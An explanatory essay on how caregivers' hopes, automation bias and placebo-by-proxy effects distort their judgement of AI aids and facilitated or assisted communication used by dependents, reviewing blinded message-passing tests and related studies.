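# How caregivers' hopes distort oversight of AI systems deployed for dependents

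## Who oversees AI on behalf of someone else, and why their judgement matters

Some people use AI systems that they did not choose, cannot adjust and cannot report on. Examples are a young child with a storytelling robot, a minimally speaking autistic teenager with a talking tablet, and someone with advanced dementia who has a robot companion. Someone else, usually a parent, guardian, teacher or clinician, has to judge whether the system helps or harms. These people often know the user better than anyone, and many badly want the system to work. Research on older treatments and teaching methods, much of it in autism, records how such judgements go wrong, and it is directly relevant to the AI products now reaching the same families.

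A study from South Korea illustrates how much can depend on one parent. In *AACessTalk*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) lent a tablet for two weeks to eleven families, each with an autistic child aged five to fifteen who spoke little. The parent says something to the child, and a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) uses the transcript to generate a new set of picture cards. The child answers by pressing cards, which the tablet reads aloud, and the model then suggests what the parent might say next. Communication aids are devices and apps that produce speech or text for people who cannot rely on speech, and specialists call the field augmentative and alternative communication (AAC).

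The parents did nearly everything else. They watched a demonstration video and decided whether their child could cope with the tablet. They supplied the child's interests and photographs of familiar people and places. During conversations they worked out what a sequence of cards meant, and each evening they scored the day's exchanges for satisfaction, smoothness and the child's engagement. All three scores rose over the two weeks, and ten of the eleven parents wanted to keep using the tablet. The researchers also tried to survey the children with a short Yes, Maybe or No questionnaire, but left out the results because they did not get valid answers from every child.

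In the study, a mother asked her six-year-old, who echoed speech but did not speak spontaneously, how he felt after his bath. He pressed the card "How about you, Mom?" twice on his tablet. She told the researchers that it felt as if he cared, and that for the first time she had shared her own story with him. He may have meant the question, but the study could not establish whether he did. More than half the cards he pressed in the two weeks came from a small fixed set that included this one, and his mother was among five parents who sometimes wondered whether their children meant anything by the cards or were treating the tablet as a game.

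The boy is a dependent, meaning a person who relies on others to choose, run or judge a system for them. His mother is an invested overseer, a caregiver or professional who has to judge a system used for a dependent and has a personal stake in its success. The stake may be financial, but it can also be years of waiting to hear from one's child, or a therapist's faith in a method. She provides human oversight, which means watching an AI system in use, with the power to correct, override or stop it.

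Caregivers oversee AI for dependents across quite different products. In communication aids, AI has moved beyond research prototypes. PRC-Saltillo's announcement *Introducing AI Features For IOS Apps* (2026) covers AI message editing, translation and image generation in four of the manufacturer's established apps. Caregivers also oversee robots and companions. For *ELLA* (2026), researchers placed an AI storytelling robot in ten children's homes for eight days. The parents picked the four words each child was to learn and kept a diary of the child's progress, though the researchers read every story beforehand for safety. Tutors and teaching tools work in much the same way. In the study behind *AutiHero* (2025), parents used AI to create stories for their autistic children, and the researchers surveyed and interviewed only the parents because reliable answers from the children are hard to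 get. That reason is fair, but it means the people overseeing the AI were the only ones asked about it. Caregivers also oversee devices and software meant as treatment.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and derives four conditions an effective overseer must meet. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, which a broken stop button does not provide. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. The third is self-control, the capacity to decide on an action and carry it through. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means the overseer must want to reduce the risk.

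A parent overseeing an AI system on a tablet at home has ample causal power, because they can put the tablet away. Their self-control is less certain. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion among the things that weaken self-control, and one parent of an autistic boy, quoted by Hawken, Falissard and colleagues (2024) in *Exit interviews from two randomised placebo-controlled phase 3 studies with caregivers*, spoke of "complete and utter exhaustion". Intentions seem to be the parent's strongest point, since a loving mother resembles neither of the overseers Sterz and colleagues use to illustrate bad intentions: a racist overseeing university admissions, and a manager who must police the fairness of a hiring system while also using it to find the best candidates.

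The mother's difficulty is in establishing the facts, as a comparison with paid overseers shows. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers in twenty minutes. Many went through the tests one by one and found this frustrating, and the researchers' main concern was how to keep such people motivated. But the participants had a printed sample solution to check against. The mother is highly motivated but has no such reference.

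Caregivers can still draw on knowledge that a stranger lacks. In the Korean study, a boy who had seen a drone on a field trip pressed "Scared". His mother had good grounds for her interpretation because she remembered that he feared heights and saw his uneasy expression. A father said he could tell that his daughter recited the same lunch every day because "sometimes that meal wasn't even served". Both parents could compare the message with something outside it. There was nothing to compare "How about you, Mom?" with, and when caregivers lack such facts, they can interpret a message as what they wish it meant.

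So hope mainly impairs a caregiver's epistemic access, and it can do so even when their intentions are blameless. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also affects people with no stake in the outcome. Sterz and colleagues add that someone who sees the machine's answer first tends to notice whatever agrees with it. They treat the effectiveness of oversight as varying by degree and context, which fits caregivers well, since a parent may be a good judge of whether a child hates the tablet but a poor judge of whether the child means the words it produces.

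### Where hope can enter

Hope can affect how an overseer chooses the system, contributes to its output and rates its effect, and whether they notice harm or decide to stop using it.

Caregivers choose a system before they have any evidence from the dependent's own use, and in choosing it they also decide what it is for. Many parents who applied to the Korean study thought the tablet was a tool for teaching language, and the researchers telephoned applicants twice to explain that they wanted to encourage natural conversation. A parent who expects a child to learn new words will look for them. Families look for help when things are going badly, and this timing alone can make a useless product look good, for reasons explained below.

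Overseers contribute to the output of the AI systems they oversee. In the Korean homes, the cards a child could press depended on the interests the parent had entered and on what the parent had just said. The researchers had told parents not to place the child's hand on the cards, but a few began by doing so or by pressing the turn button themselves. One mother explained that she had thought her son should pick a topic, an action and an emotion in order. He disliked this and stopped using the tablet, and she let him press what he wanted. AI aids come closest to facilitated communication when parents intervene in this way. In that technique, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is supposedly typing. A helper who unknowingly shapes a message will then mistake it for the other person's own.

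Caregivers' hopes can most obviously distort oversight when they rate the system. *Placebo by proxy expectations toward acupuncture change over time*, a survey of parents whose children had acupuncture around surgery, describes how parents may take any sign as a response to the treatment, whether or not there is a real effect. A five-point scale for "engagement" leaves a lot of room for this. The person filling it in has often also chosen the system and helped produce the output, so an early error carries into the later judgement with nobody new to catch it.

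According to the same survey, parents may ignore negative changes or explain them away, which is dangerous when an overseer has to notice harm or decide to stop. Czerniak, Oberlander and colleagues (2020), in *“Placebo by Proxy” and “Nocebo by Proxy” in Children*, raise the possibility that a useless treatment continues only because the people around the patient feel better about it or feel committed to it, which they say researchers had yet to study systematically. Investigators can also miss harms because of what they ask. Hawken and colleagues interviewed parents at length about changes during a drug trial but had no prompts about side effects, so they heard of harms only when a parent volunteered them. Some dependents can signal for themselves. In the Korean study, three children found and pressed a hidden button that ended the conversation, and a fourth closed the tablet's case and said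 "End". Somebody still has to decide whether the child means "I have finished" or "I don't want this".

### Telling real improvement from apparent improvement

An invented trial shows how the errors add up. Sixty autistic children usually have about ten outbursts a week each. Their parents hear of a calming AI app and sign up during a bad stretch, when the count is fourteen. Thirty children get the app, and thirty get a lookalike that does nothing useful. No family knows which it has. Two months later, parents record in their diaries seven outbursts a week with the app and eight with the lookalike. A parent in the app group has seen the outbursts halve and will probably tell other parents so.

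Most of that fall is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. These children were likely to drift back from fourteen towards ten anyway. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, explain why trials of pain treatments are prone to it. Patients may seek out a study when their pain is at its worst, and researchers often admit only people whose pain is bad enough to leave room for improvement. Remedies include taking several measurements before treatment starts and using a comparison group. Even an observer with no hopes for the outcome would make the error if they had only the "before" and "after" figures.

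The placebo response is all improvement recorded after an inactive treatment, whatever its cause, so here it is the dummy group's whole fall from fourteen to eight. Such responses can be large in children. *Teenagers' and parental attitudes towards the use of placebo pills* cites pooled response rates of 41% in trials for functional abdominal pain and 46% in trials for migraine. Hawken and colleagues interviewed eleven caregivers whose children had been in autism trials of the drug bumetanide, before anyone in the interviews knew who had received it. Three of the four caregivers in the drug group reported improvement, as did six of the seven in the placebo group, including the three who gave the strongest reports. Eleven people are too few to compare the groups, and they were looking back over as much as a year. But the interviews show that a parent can describe a major improvement in a child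 who has had no active drug.

Placebo by proxy is the part of a placebo response that arises through the caregiver, who may see the dependent differently or treat the dependent differently. Suppose the diaries in the dummy group show eight outbursts a week, but cameras in the homes count nine. Regression to the mean explains the fall from fourteen to ten. Of the other two outbursts, one has really disappeared, perhaps because hopeful parents are calmer and provoke fewer quarrels, and the other still happens but the parents no longer record it. In practice, the two effects are hard to separate. *Placebo by Proxy in Neonatal Randomized Controlled Trials* describes a study in which children aged two to five took a flower remedy for temper tantrums. The tantrums became rarer and milder, and these changes closely tracked what the parents believed about the remedy. As Czerniak and colleagues point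 out, it is unclear whether the children's behaviour changed, the parents' perception of it changed, or both. The difference matters because a calmer home benefits the child even if the app did not cause it, whereas failing to record an outburst benefits no one.

To compare results across different scales, researchers use an effect size, which is the difference between two groups or time points divided by the spread of the scores. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. If the standard deviation in the invented trial is four outbursts, the app's advantage of one outburst over the dummy gives an effect size of 0.25, which most researchers would call small. The drop from fourteen to seven that parents in the app group saw gives 1.75, so without the dummy group the app would look seven times as effective as it is.

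The invented trial also had blinding, which keeps a rater or participant from knowing which treatment a person received or which answer the investigators expect. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled research on what happens without it. Its cleanest evidence on scores that call for judgement comes from a single study of trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. The unblinded assessors overstated the benefit by about 0.2 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.4. In the invented trial, that would be 0.8 of an outburst a week, nearly as much as the app's whole effect. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that patients rating themselves exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations, which would be more than two outbursts a week. A parent is partly an assessor of someone else and partly a participant with hopes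 of their own. However, Pitre and colleagues found no clear difference on scored outcomes when they compared separate trials with and without blinding of patients and clinicians. They had little confidence in that result.

The Korean study had no dummy tablet and no comparison group, and every parent who gave a score knew what the tablet was supposed to do. The count of conversations is not quite neutral evidence either, because the researchers sent a reminder each morning and tied most of the payment to using the tablet on at least nine of the fourteen days. Choi and colleagues caution that the rise in parents' confidence is difficult to attribute to two weeks with the tablet. The children's engagement scores need the same caution, because they could have risen if the tablet helped the children converse or if it only made their parents more hopeful.

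## Blinded tests of who writes the messages in facilitated communication

Whether the Korean boy meant "How about you, Mom?" is a question of authorship, meaning whose thoughts and choices determined the message's content. In the early 1990s, researchers found a way to answer that question for facilitated communication (FC), in which a helper, called the facilitator, supports a disabled person's hand during typing. They showed the disabled person something the facilitator had not seen and asked the person to report it. Because the facilitator is often a parent, teacher or care assistant, the tests compared what caregivers sincerely believed with what their typing partners could tell them.

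### From FC to letterboards

Rosemary Crossley pioneered facilitated communication (FC) in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University later brought it to the United States. The facilitator usually supports the person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder at a keyboard or communication board (Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, 2018, *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*). Proponents claim that FC reveals unsuspected literacy. They say the person's mind is intact and the main difficulty is controlling movement.

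In *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance*, speech-language pathologist Barry Prizant (2026) recalls a packed session at an American autism conference in July 1991, when FC was still new there. At least half the audience were parents, and the session quickly became a series of testimonials, including one that FC "works for everybody in our workshop". Prizant and the other panellists asked what "it works" meant and how a movement problem could explain the social difficulties of autistic people who speak fluently. Afterwards, two parents warned him that questioning FC in public would ruin his professional reputation. He now supports assisted communication.

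Assisted spelling covers the later variants of facilitated communication, chiefly the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, in which the helper holds the letterboard or keyboard and gives prompts. Soma Mukhopadhyay created the Rapid Prompting Method in India more than thirty years ago for her autistic son, Tito. Elizabeth Vosseller, who trained under her, founded Spelling to Communicate, which has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries. These details come from the Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The reporter watched one of Mukhopadhyay's sessions, which cost $110 for 45 minutes. Ally Betchan, who is 22 and does not speak, pointed to letters on a clear plastic sheet, spelled "DONNA KNOWS" and seemed to get stuck. Mukhopadhyay occasionally tapped beneath the board or leaned toward a letter, and Ally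 eventually spelled "CARING HURTS". Her mother, aunt and grandmother smiled, and her aunt said they didn't need data to know that it was real.

Practitioners of assisted spelling insist that it has nothing to do with FC because they do not rely on touch. In FC, the helper supports the person's hand. *Voices from the past* explains that in the Rapid Prompting Method, the helper holds and moves the board while the person moves their own hand. The helper therefore can't steer a message by guiding the hand, but can still move the board to meet a finger or give a prompt at the right moment. Mukhopadhyay and Vosseller both acknowledge that helpers can steer responses. Mukhopadhyay told the reporter that she often sees parents do it out of enthusiasm, but that it would be wrong for her "to come in between the parent and the child".

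### How a message-passing test works

Suppose Ana, who is disabled, types while Ruth supports her wrist. A tester shows each of them pictures of everyday things and asks Ana to type what she sees. A screen between them keeps each from seeing the other's picture.

On some trials, the facilitator and the person being facilitated both see a cup. Either of them could have written "cup", so a right answer doesn't show who wrote it. These trials do show that the pair can produce a sensible word in this room with this tester watching, which makes it harder to blame the surroundings if they fail later.

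On other trials, only Ana sees the cup. If the message is "cup", it must have come from Ana, unless Ruth peeked or guessed. Random letters are harder to interpret, because Ana may not know the word or may not want to answer.

In the most informative trials, Ana and Ruth see different pictures, such as a cup for Ana and a shoe for Ruth. The answer "cup" suggests that Ana wrote the message, and "shoe" suggests that Ruth did. Ana has not seen the shoe, and neither nerves nor trouble finding words would make her name the picture on Ruth's card. With ten trials of each kind, the results might follow one of these patterns.

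| Both see the same picture | They see different pictures | Only Ana sees a picture | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 right | Ana's picture named 9 times, Ruth's never | 9 right | Ana is the author |
| 9 right | Ruth's picture named 7 times, Ana's never | None right | Ruth is the author |
| 9 right | Ana's picture named 4 times, Ruth's 4 times | 4 right | Ana can pass on information, but Ruth is also influencing the typing |
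| 1 right | Neither picture named | None right | Nothing about authorship; the task or the typing itself may be too hard |

If the facilitator knows which objects might come up, correct guesses can make the results harder to interpret. *Controlled Studies*, a list of FC experiments on a website run by critics of the technique, includes a 1994 study in which the facilitators knew the pool of items and guessed 19% of the answers correctly. A good tester uses items that the facilitator cannot predict.

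Naming a cup is a simple and fair task. The pairs who took these tests had usually been producing whole sentences, and someone who can write about their feelings should be able to write "cup" at least some of the time.

### FC under test

In *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993), Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues tested the twelve most competent FC users living at an institutional autism programme, together with nine people who facilitated for them. Nine of the twelve reportedly typed full sentences or held extended conversations, according to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on the same critics' website. The facilitators believed firmly in FC, and the researchers fully expected to find some evidence for it. The facilitators asked the participants for consent through FC, explaining that the study would prove the words were the participants'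 own, and every participant typed a positive reply. As a precaution, the researchers also asked parents, guardians or the institution's consent committee.

Participants typed with a facilitator who could not see the picture, with a facilitator who saw either the same picture or a different one, and without physical help. Judges unfamiliar with facilitated communication scored the answers. The post reports 180 trials without one clearly correct response to the participant's card. It does not count the trials with matching pictures separately, so the total cannot show how much accuracy depended on what the facilitator knew. Wheeler and colleagues report that when the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for pictures that the facilitator had seen and the participant had not, which does show that dependence.

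Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 autistic people with screened facilitators, then tested them again after 20 hours of FC training. None showed unexpected literacy in either test, but some of the facilitators had reported new communicative abilities during the training sessions.

*Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) came two decades later and is the most informative study. It set out to test every regular FC user in the two schools that practised it in a Finnish city of about 200,000 people. Testing everyone in one place left proponents less room to answer a negative result by saying that FC works for somebody else. All eleven children, aged seven to fifteen, took part. Five had autism, two had Down syndrome and four had severe to profound intellectual disabilities. They had used FC for one to three years. Based on what they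 typed, school staff considered six of them intellectually normal or even superior.

When the facilitator knew the answer, the children typed it correctly in 81 of 100 trials. When the facilitator did not know it, or in a few cases could not see the keyboard, they typed a correct or partly correct answer in 3 of 190. The children were tested on the same familiar objects, such as a ball and a watch, with the facilitator's eyes closed and then open. Accuracy was 2% with eyes closed and 88% with eyes open, a difference that the difficulty of the objects can hardly explain.

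The wrong answers, like the scores, suggest that the facilitators wrote the messages. In one task the researchers showed each child a picture of a sleeping rabbit and gave the facilitator only the word "sleeps". Four of the typed answers mentioned a girl, and none mentioned a rabbit. In a reading task, the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of the 72 answers for which the child had seen a different word. One of the three correct answers was "pocket knife", an object that had already come up twice in testing. The same child had typed "pocket knife" just before, while looking at a ball, so the correct answer was probably a lucky guess by the facilitator.

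The researchers also turned the paper keyboard face down while the facilitators' eyes were closed. Two of the nine children turned it back over, and the other seven kept tapping the blank side.

Children who could already write a little wrote worse with FC. One boy could write his name with a pen, but with a facilitator whose eyes were closed he produced "gåujy". A girl typed nonsense through FC but on her own wrote a nearly perfect Finnish sentence about a teddy bear eating honey. The adults' belief in a hidden ability obscured what these children could already do. Four of the eleven children sometimes seemed to resist FC by force or by spitting and kicking, and several also did so during ordinary school days. Families and schools nevertheless agreed that FC was reliable.

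Nobody independently checked that the speech therapist followed the procedure, and the study's facilitators closed their eyes instead of wearing eye patches, so they could have peeked. But peeking would have made FC look better. A scorer who knew neither the study's purpose nor the conditions rescored about a quarter of the answers and agreed with the original scores 99% of the time.

One child stopped after the object-naming task. Her mother valued the messages highly, and school staff worried about how the accumulating negative evidence would affect the mother, so the researchers and the mother agreed to excuse the girl from the remaining tasks. The decision was kind, but it put concern for an invested overseer ahead of finishing a test of what her daughter could say.

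*Controlled Studies* lists about forty experiments covering roughly 300 disabled people, some of whom may have taken part in more than one. The compilers count seven people who appeared to pass messages through facilitated communication (FC): two of eight in a 1995 study, two of seven in a 1994 study and three of eighteen in a 1993 conference paper. They call all seven results questionable or open to other explanations. One person from the 1994 study, when retested, passed no verified message through FC but scored 100% by exchanging pictures. The compilers are committed opponents of FC and mix journal articles with posters, so their list is no substitute for a formal review, though it is more useful for including results that are awkward for their position.

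### The reviews, and what nobody has tested

The International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication set up a committee to prepare its position on facilitated communication. The committee's 2014 review, *Facilitated communication and authorship*, sorted the literature into experiments on authorship, descriptions of the typed output, qualitative studies and anecdotes. The reviewers used only the experiments to decide who was writing, because an analysis of someone's vocabulary is irrelevant if the words may be someone else's. They found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control".

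Hemsley and colleagues repeated the search for the years 2014 to 2018. Eighteen papers qualified, and none contained a new experiment on authorship. Three were qualitative studies that took the typed words as the participants' own, and fifteen were commentaries, all but one critical. The review therefore found no new failed tests, and no evidence from proponents to overturn the earlier ones.

FC failed its tests, but assisted spelling has hardly been tested, and people on both sides tend to blur this difference. *Rapid prompting method and autism spectrum disorder* (Schlosser, Hemsley and colleagues, 2019) found no study of the Rapid Prompting Method that met its criteria. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Shane and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to newer variants. The search produced 5,856 records, none of which contained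 an adequate test of authorship, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* (2026). The newsletter Thinking Person's Guide to Autism objected to The Transmitter's headline because the reviewers themselves call their review "empty". The objection is fair to the extent that an empty review cannot show that spellers failed.

Schlosser and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people should not start or continue using these methods until someone has tested them. *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free* gives as reasons that a closely related method failed and that attributing words to the wrong person can do serious harm. But Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, told the New York Times that concerns about influence must be weighed against the danger of underestimating people who do understand. Both dangers are real, and a family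 needs a test to find out which one they face.

The Journal of Autism and Developmental Disorders was due to publish a message-passing study of the Rapid Prompting Method in 2018. The study was meant to include several people but ended up with one, a minimally verbal young man whose mother was his facilitator. According to The Transmitter, the researchers ran blinded and unblinded tests and found no evidence of authentic communication. The mother then revoked her consent. She had told others in the community that she was taking part, so she said a single-case study would expose her identity. The journal never published the paper. *Actually there are published authorship results for S2C/RPM… and they aren’t good*, another post by the critics, adds that she complained to the university, which cited minor lapses, including one researcher's expired ethics certification. Her worry about privacy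 was reasonable. But the only known formal test of assisted spelling now survives only as a summary, and one failed case is weak evidence about other spellers.

The same post collects informal tests, several of them from *Strange Son*, a memoir by Portia Iversen, a mother who helped bring the Rapid Prompting Method to America. Tito Mukhopadhyay once went out to lunch with his father, and when his mother asked what he had eaten, he spelled the wrong food. Another time, researchers read him a story while his mother was out of the room. When she was back beside him, he could not answer a single question about it, though Iversen recalled that he had earlier held a long conversation about philosophy. After the lunch, his mother reportedly decided to ask only questions she could be sure he was answering correctly. A parent who does this will rarely see a wrong answer and will never find out whether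 her child is the one answering.

A better-documented episode comes from a Pennsylvania lawsuit. A teacher took questions from a history exam to a spelling clinic, where the student's answers were wrong until his communication partner asked for the answer key, and right afterwards. The teacher also thought the student seemed anxious at first, which proponents could cite to explain the wrong answers, and she worked for the school district that was fighting his family in court. The trial judge found the staff's observations compelling. Nicole Reimann, a lawyer writing alongside Prizant, recounts that a federal appeals court later held that a jury could side with the student. The court relied partly on his testimony that the letterboard worked for him. That testimony is hard to separate from the method in dispute, because he can say only a few words.

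### The case for looking again

The best-known evidence for assisted spelling is *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (2020), by the University of Virginia psychologist Vikram Jaswal and colleagues. Nine autistic people experienced with letterboards wore eye-tracking headgear while they answered questions. They looked at most letters about half a second before pointing to them, according to The Transmitter's *Debate unfurls over inclusivity and authenticity in research* (2023). The researchers argued that the participants were spelling their own thoughts, because someone who waits for a cue before every letter should not point so quickly or look ahead so regularly. Awetism's *All About Spelling to Communicate* quotes the researchers' caution that they were not claiming all nonspeaking autistic people can learn to do this.

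The result shows that these spellers, unlike the Finnish children who tapped at blank cardboard, were attending to the letters and aiming at them. But a person can look at a letter because they have chosen it or because something the helper did has just drawn them to it, and the gaze comes before the point in both cases. The study shows who was looking and pointing but doesn't establish who chose the letters. A message-passing test with the same nine people could have helped to settle that.

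Jaswal decided against a blinded test because an unfamiliar experimental setting might make participants anxious. Katharine Beals, who teaches in Drexel University's autism programme and published a critique of the study, asked why the headgear would not have done the same, which is a hard question to answer. She also argued, less convincingly, that people who can pronounce words and type sophisticated answers should be able to speak those answers too, noting that all but one of the nine could say short phrases or sentences. Her argument assumes that speaking at length is no harder for them than pointing, which proponents deny.

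Other studies have looked at movement and language. For *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, a case report, researchers put motion sensors on the fingers of one autistic man and his facilitator. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, a paper by proponents, cites the finding that his finger accelerated towards the letters before the facilitator's did. It also cites analyses in which FC users show distinctive language. If the motion data are right, the facilitator was not simply moving this man's hand. But the data cover only one person, and the person who started a movement may not be the one who chose the word. Saloviita and colleagues respond to the language argument by noting that odd spellings and phrases could be by-products of two people typing with one finger. They say that facts the facilitator did not know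 would be much better evidence, but only if somebody controls what the facilitator knows.

A later study by Jaswal's group tested whether nonspeaking people have the basic knowledge that spelling requires. Thirty-one autistic teenagers and adults tapped letters as they flashed on a tablet. According to IFLScience's *Surprising claims for literacy skills among nonspeaking autistic people*, more than half were significantly faster when the sequence spelled something they could anticipate, but not when it consisted of meaningless symbols or a backwards phrase. Knowing which letter tends to come next is a real skill that many professionals would not have expected, but it falls well short of composing a sentence. *Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, the critics' reply, suggests more direct tests, such as asking the person to put the label "dog" on a picture of a dog. The participants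 had spent an average of more than five years in letterboard programmes, so they do not represent nonspeaking people in general.

### Do the tests make people fail?

Proponents' main objection to message-passing tests is that they are stressful and unfair. Many disabled people have had their intelligence doubted for years, and Vosseller compares them with deaf people, whom hearing society once dismissed as cognitively impaired. Being tested by a stranger could plausibly make someone freeze.

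FC researchers designed their tests to address this objection. The Finnish tester was the school's own speech therapist, who already knew the children. She worked mostly in her usual room, used no screens, and stopped when a child or facilitator seemed uncomfortable. *Controlled Studies* describes a 1995 experiment in which Montee and colleagues also ended sessions when people seemed anxious. They concluded that anxiety did not explain the failures. In another experiment it describes, Vazquez ran the tests as a game over five months. One participant who was looking at a banana typed "little green garbage truck".

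That answer is also relevant to the claim that autistic people struggle to find an exact word on demand. The sleeping rabbit task is relevant too, because Saloviita and colleagues accepted loose descriptions in it, and the children still did no better than when they had to name a picture.

Anxiety could explain silence, gibberish or a general drop in accuracy, but it cannot easily explain why the same child in the same room types "ball" when the facilitator has seen the ball and fails when she hasn't. In the Finnish picture-naming task, the facilitators had no particular reason to be tense, because they had pictures in front of them and did not know that the children's were different. The results are therefore hard to attribute, as a defender of FC might, to tension spreading from facilitators who know they are working blind. Of the 24 intelligible answers, 13 contained things that appeared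 only in the facilitators' pictures, and none described the children's.

These replies concern facilitated communication, so they don't rule out the possibility that a badly run test of assisted spelling would upset people. That possibility is a reason to run the tests well. It doesn't justify never running them, because nobody could then discover that someone else was writing a speller's words.

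### People who type on their own

In *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, a commentary in the journal Autism Research, Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026) shifted the argument from who writes the messages to whether the training can teach people to type. Their abstract says critics have over-interpreted evidence that influence can occur during training to mean that it always occurs and that nobody trained this way ever learns to type independently. They point to independent typers who credit the help they received. They argue that a learner may need support at first and outgrow it, and that researchers should find out who does and how. According to The Transmitter, however, they do not want more message-passing studies and think a randomised trial would be premature.

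Beals, Hemsley and colleagues (2026) disputed the commentary in *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication*, a letter to the journal. Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026) titled their reply *Independent typers exist*, after what they think is their strongest point.

Some researchers with no attachment to FC accept that point. Helen Tager-Flusberg of Boston University says proponents are not interested in objective evaluation, but she has also called it "anti-science" to deny that anyone at all can communicate independently. In 2023 she and Connie Kasari of the University of California, Los Angeles invited two typers to a scientific meeting. Kasari had previously held long online conversations with them without a facilitator present. Howard Shane, who had run a blinded FC test in an abuse case in 1992, resigned from the group in protest. He said one of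 the typers was a "known facilitated person" and challenged the organisers to arrange a double-blind test. The Transmitter noted that this man appeared to have occasional help from someone off-screen.

Mukhopadhyay's own count is more useful than any single case. She told the New York Times that of the thousands of nonspeakers who have trained with her, about fifteen, or less than 1%, went on to write or type on a keyboard by themselves. Tito is one of them, and his case is the clearest evidence that this outcome is possible. But as a boy he spelled the wrong lunch, so eventual independence does not validate every earlier message. Nor does his case establish that the method taught him. One of the Finnish children began to read and write short words after about a year of FC, and the researchers could not tell whether FC had played any part.

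David Amaral, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Davis, who invited the commentary as the journal's editor, takes a middle position. He thinks some autistic people may benefit, particularly those who later spell independently. He disagrees with the commentary about message passing, which he considers "a very reasonable strategy", provided that researchers test enough people to see that it works for some and not for others.

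Small studies can easily miss a rare ability. If one user in a hundred wrote their own messages, a study of eleven people would have only about a 10% chance of including such a person, and researchers would need about 300 people for a 95% chance. The FC experiments together tested roughly that many people and found seven questionable passes, so a large undetected group of FC users who write their own messages is unlikely, but a very small one is possible. For assisted spelling, the evidence so far comes from one person and an unpublished paper, though Woolgar is now running blinded tests.

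A family deciding whether to believe a particular message can check whether their own child can tell them something they do not already know, without waiting for 300 volunteers. The father who took Tito to lunch unintentionally set up that test, and his wife learned more from the wrong answer than she could have from any number of right answers about things she already knew.

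## Experiments on how helpers come to believe what they hope

The facilitators who failed message-passing tests had produced the words themselves and sincerely believed that someone else had. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, in *Clever Hands* (2003), point out that hundreds of people have reported this impression and are unlikely all to be lying. Their title alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed, in 1904, to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans was responding to the movements of his trainer, Wilhelm von Osten, who leaned forward when somebody asked a question and straightened up once Hans had tapped enough times. Von Osten vehemently denied influencing Hans, even after investigators explained to him how he did it.

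Psychologists have since produced such mistakes in experiments to vary one possible cause at a time. Hope is one cause, but several others would mislead even a caregiver who had no preference about the outcome.

### Answering for someone else without noticing

One explanation for FC is the ideomotor effect, in which thinking about a movement produces a slight, unintended one. A weight on a string, for instance, may begin to swing when the person holding it imagines it swinging. In *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response* (1998), Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues taught forty college students FC from a commercial training video. The students then facilitated for a woman who was introduced as developmentally disabled and unable to speak, but was actually working with the researchers. The students had received information, most of which she did not know, and 89% gave answers that matched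 it. All forty credited her with at least part of the communication, and most credited her with all of it.

Students who responded more as facilitators also tended to respond more in a pendulum test, which fits the ideomotor explanation. But a tremor is enough to move a pendulum, while typing a sentence takes dozens of correct choices in the right order. Wegner and colleagues doubt that such small movements can account for long messages. *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?*, a post on the FC critics' website, raises the same doubt. It cites a 1997 study by Emiko Kezuka, who noticed visual cues as well as touch: fingers moving above the letters, a wavering head, and eyes that stopped near the right answer. A helper who only holds a letterboard could give all of these visual cues.

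Wegner and colleagues propose instead that facilitators press keys in the ordinary way but separately misjudge who pressed them. People usually recognise an action as their own because they see themselves do it, feel their muscles move and remember thinking of it first. When two people have their hands on one keyboard, it is hard to see who is moving, and feedback from the muscles is surprisingly faint. The helper may well have thought of the word first, but the other person could also have caused the key press, and a helper who believes this will credit them with it.

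To study the key-pressing separately, the researchers asked 64 Harvard undergraduates, each alone at a keyboard, to answer yes/no questions as randomly as they could. On easy questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, 82% of their "random" answers were correct, compared with 54% on questions few people could answer, such as whether Alfred Hitchcock ate meat. Sixteen other people, coached to flip a coin in their heads, still got 64% of the easy questions right, and travellers waiting for trains in Boston got 90%, which suggests the effect wasn't just due to students not taking the instruction seriously.

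The second experiment came closest to studying hope. The researchers told 27 of 60 students that those who answered most randomly could win $50. These students estimated that 52% of their answers were correct, when the true figure was 64%. Students without the prize estimated 57% and scored 60%. Wanting to succeed made students think their answers were more random, although they were not. This was one small experiment with a modest prize.

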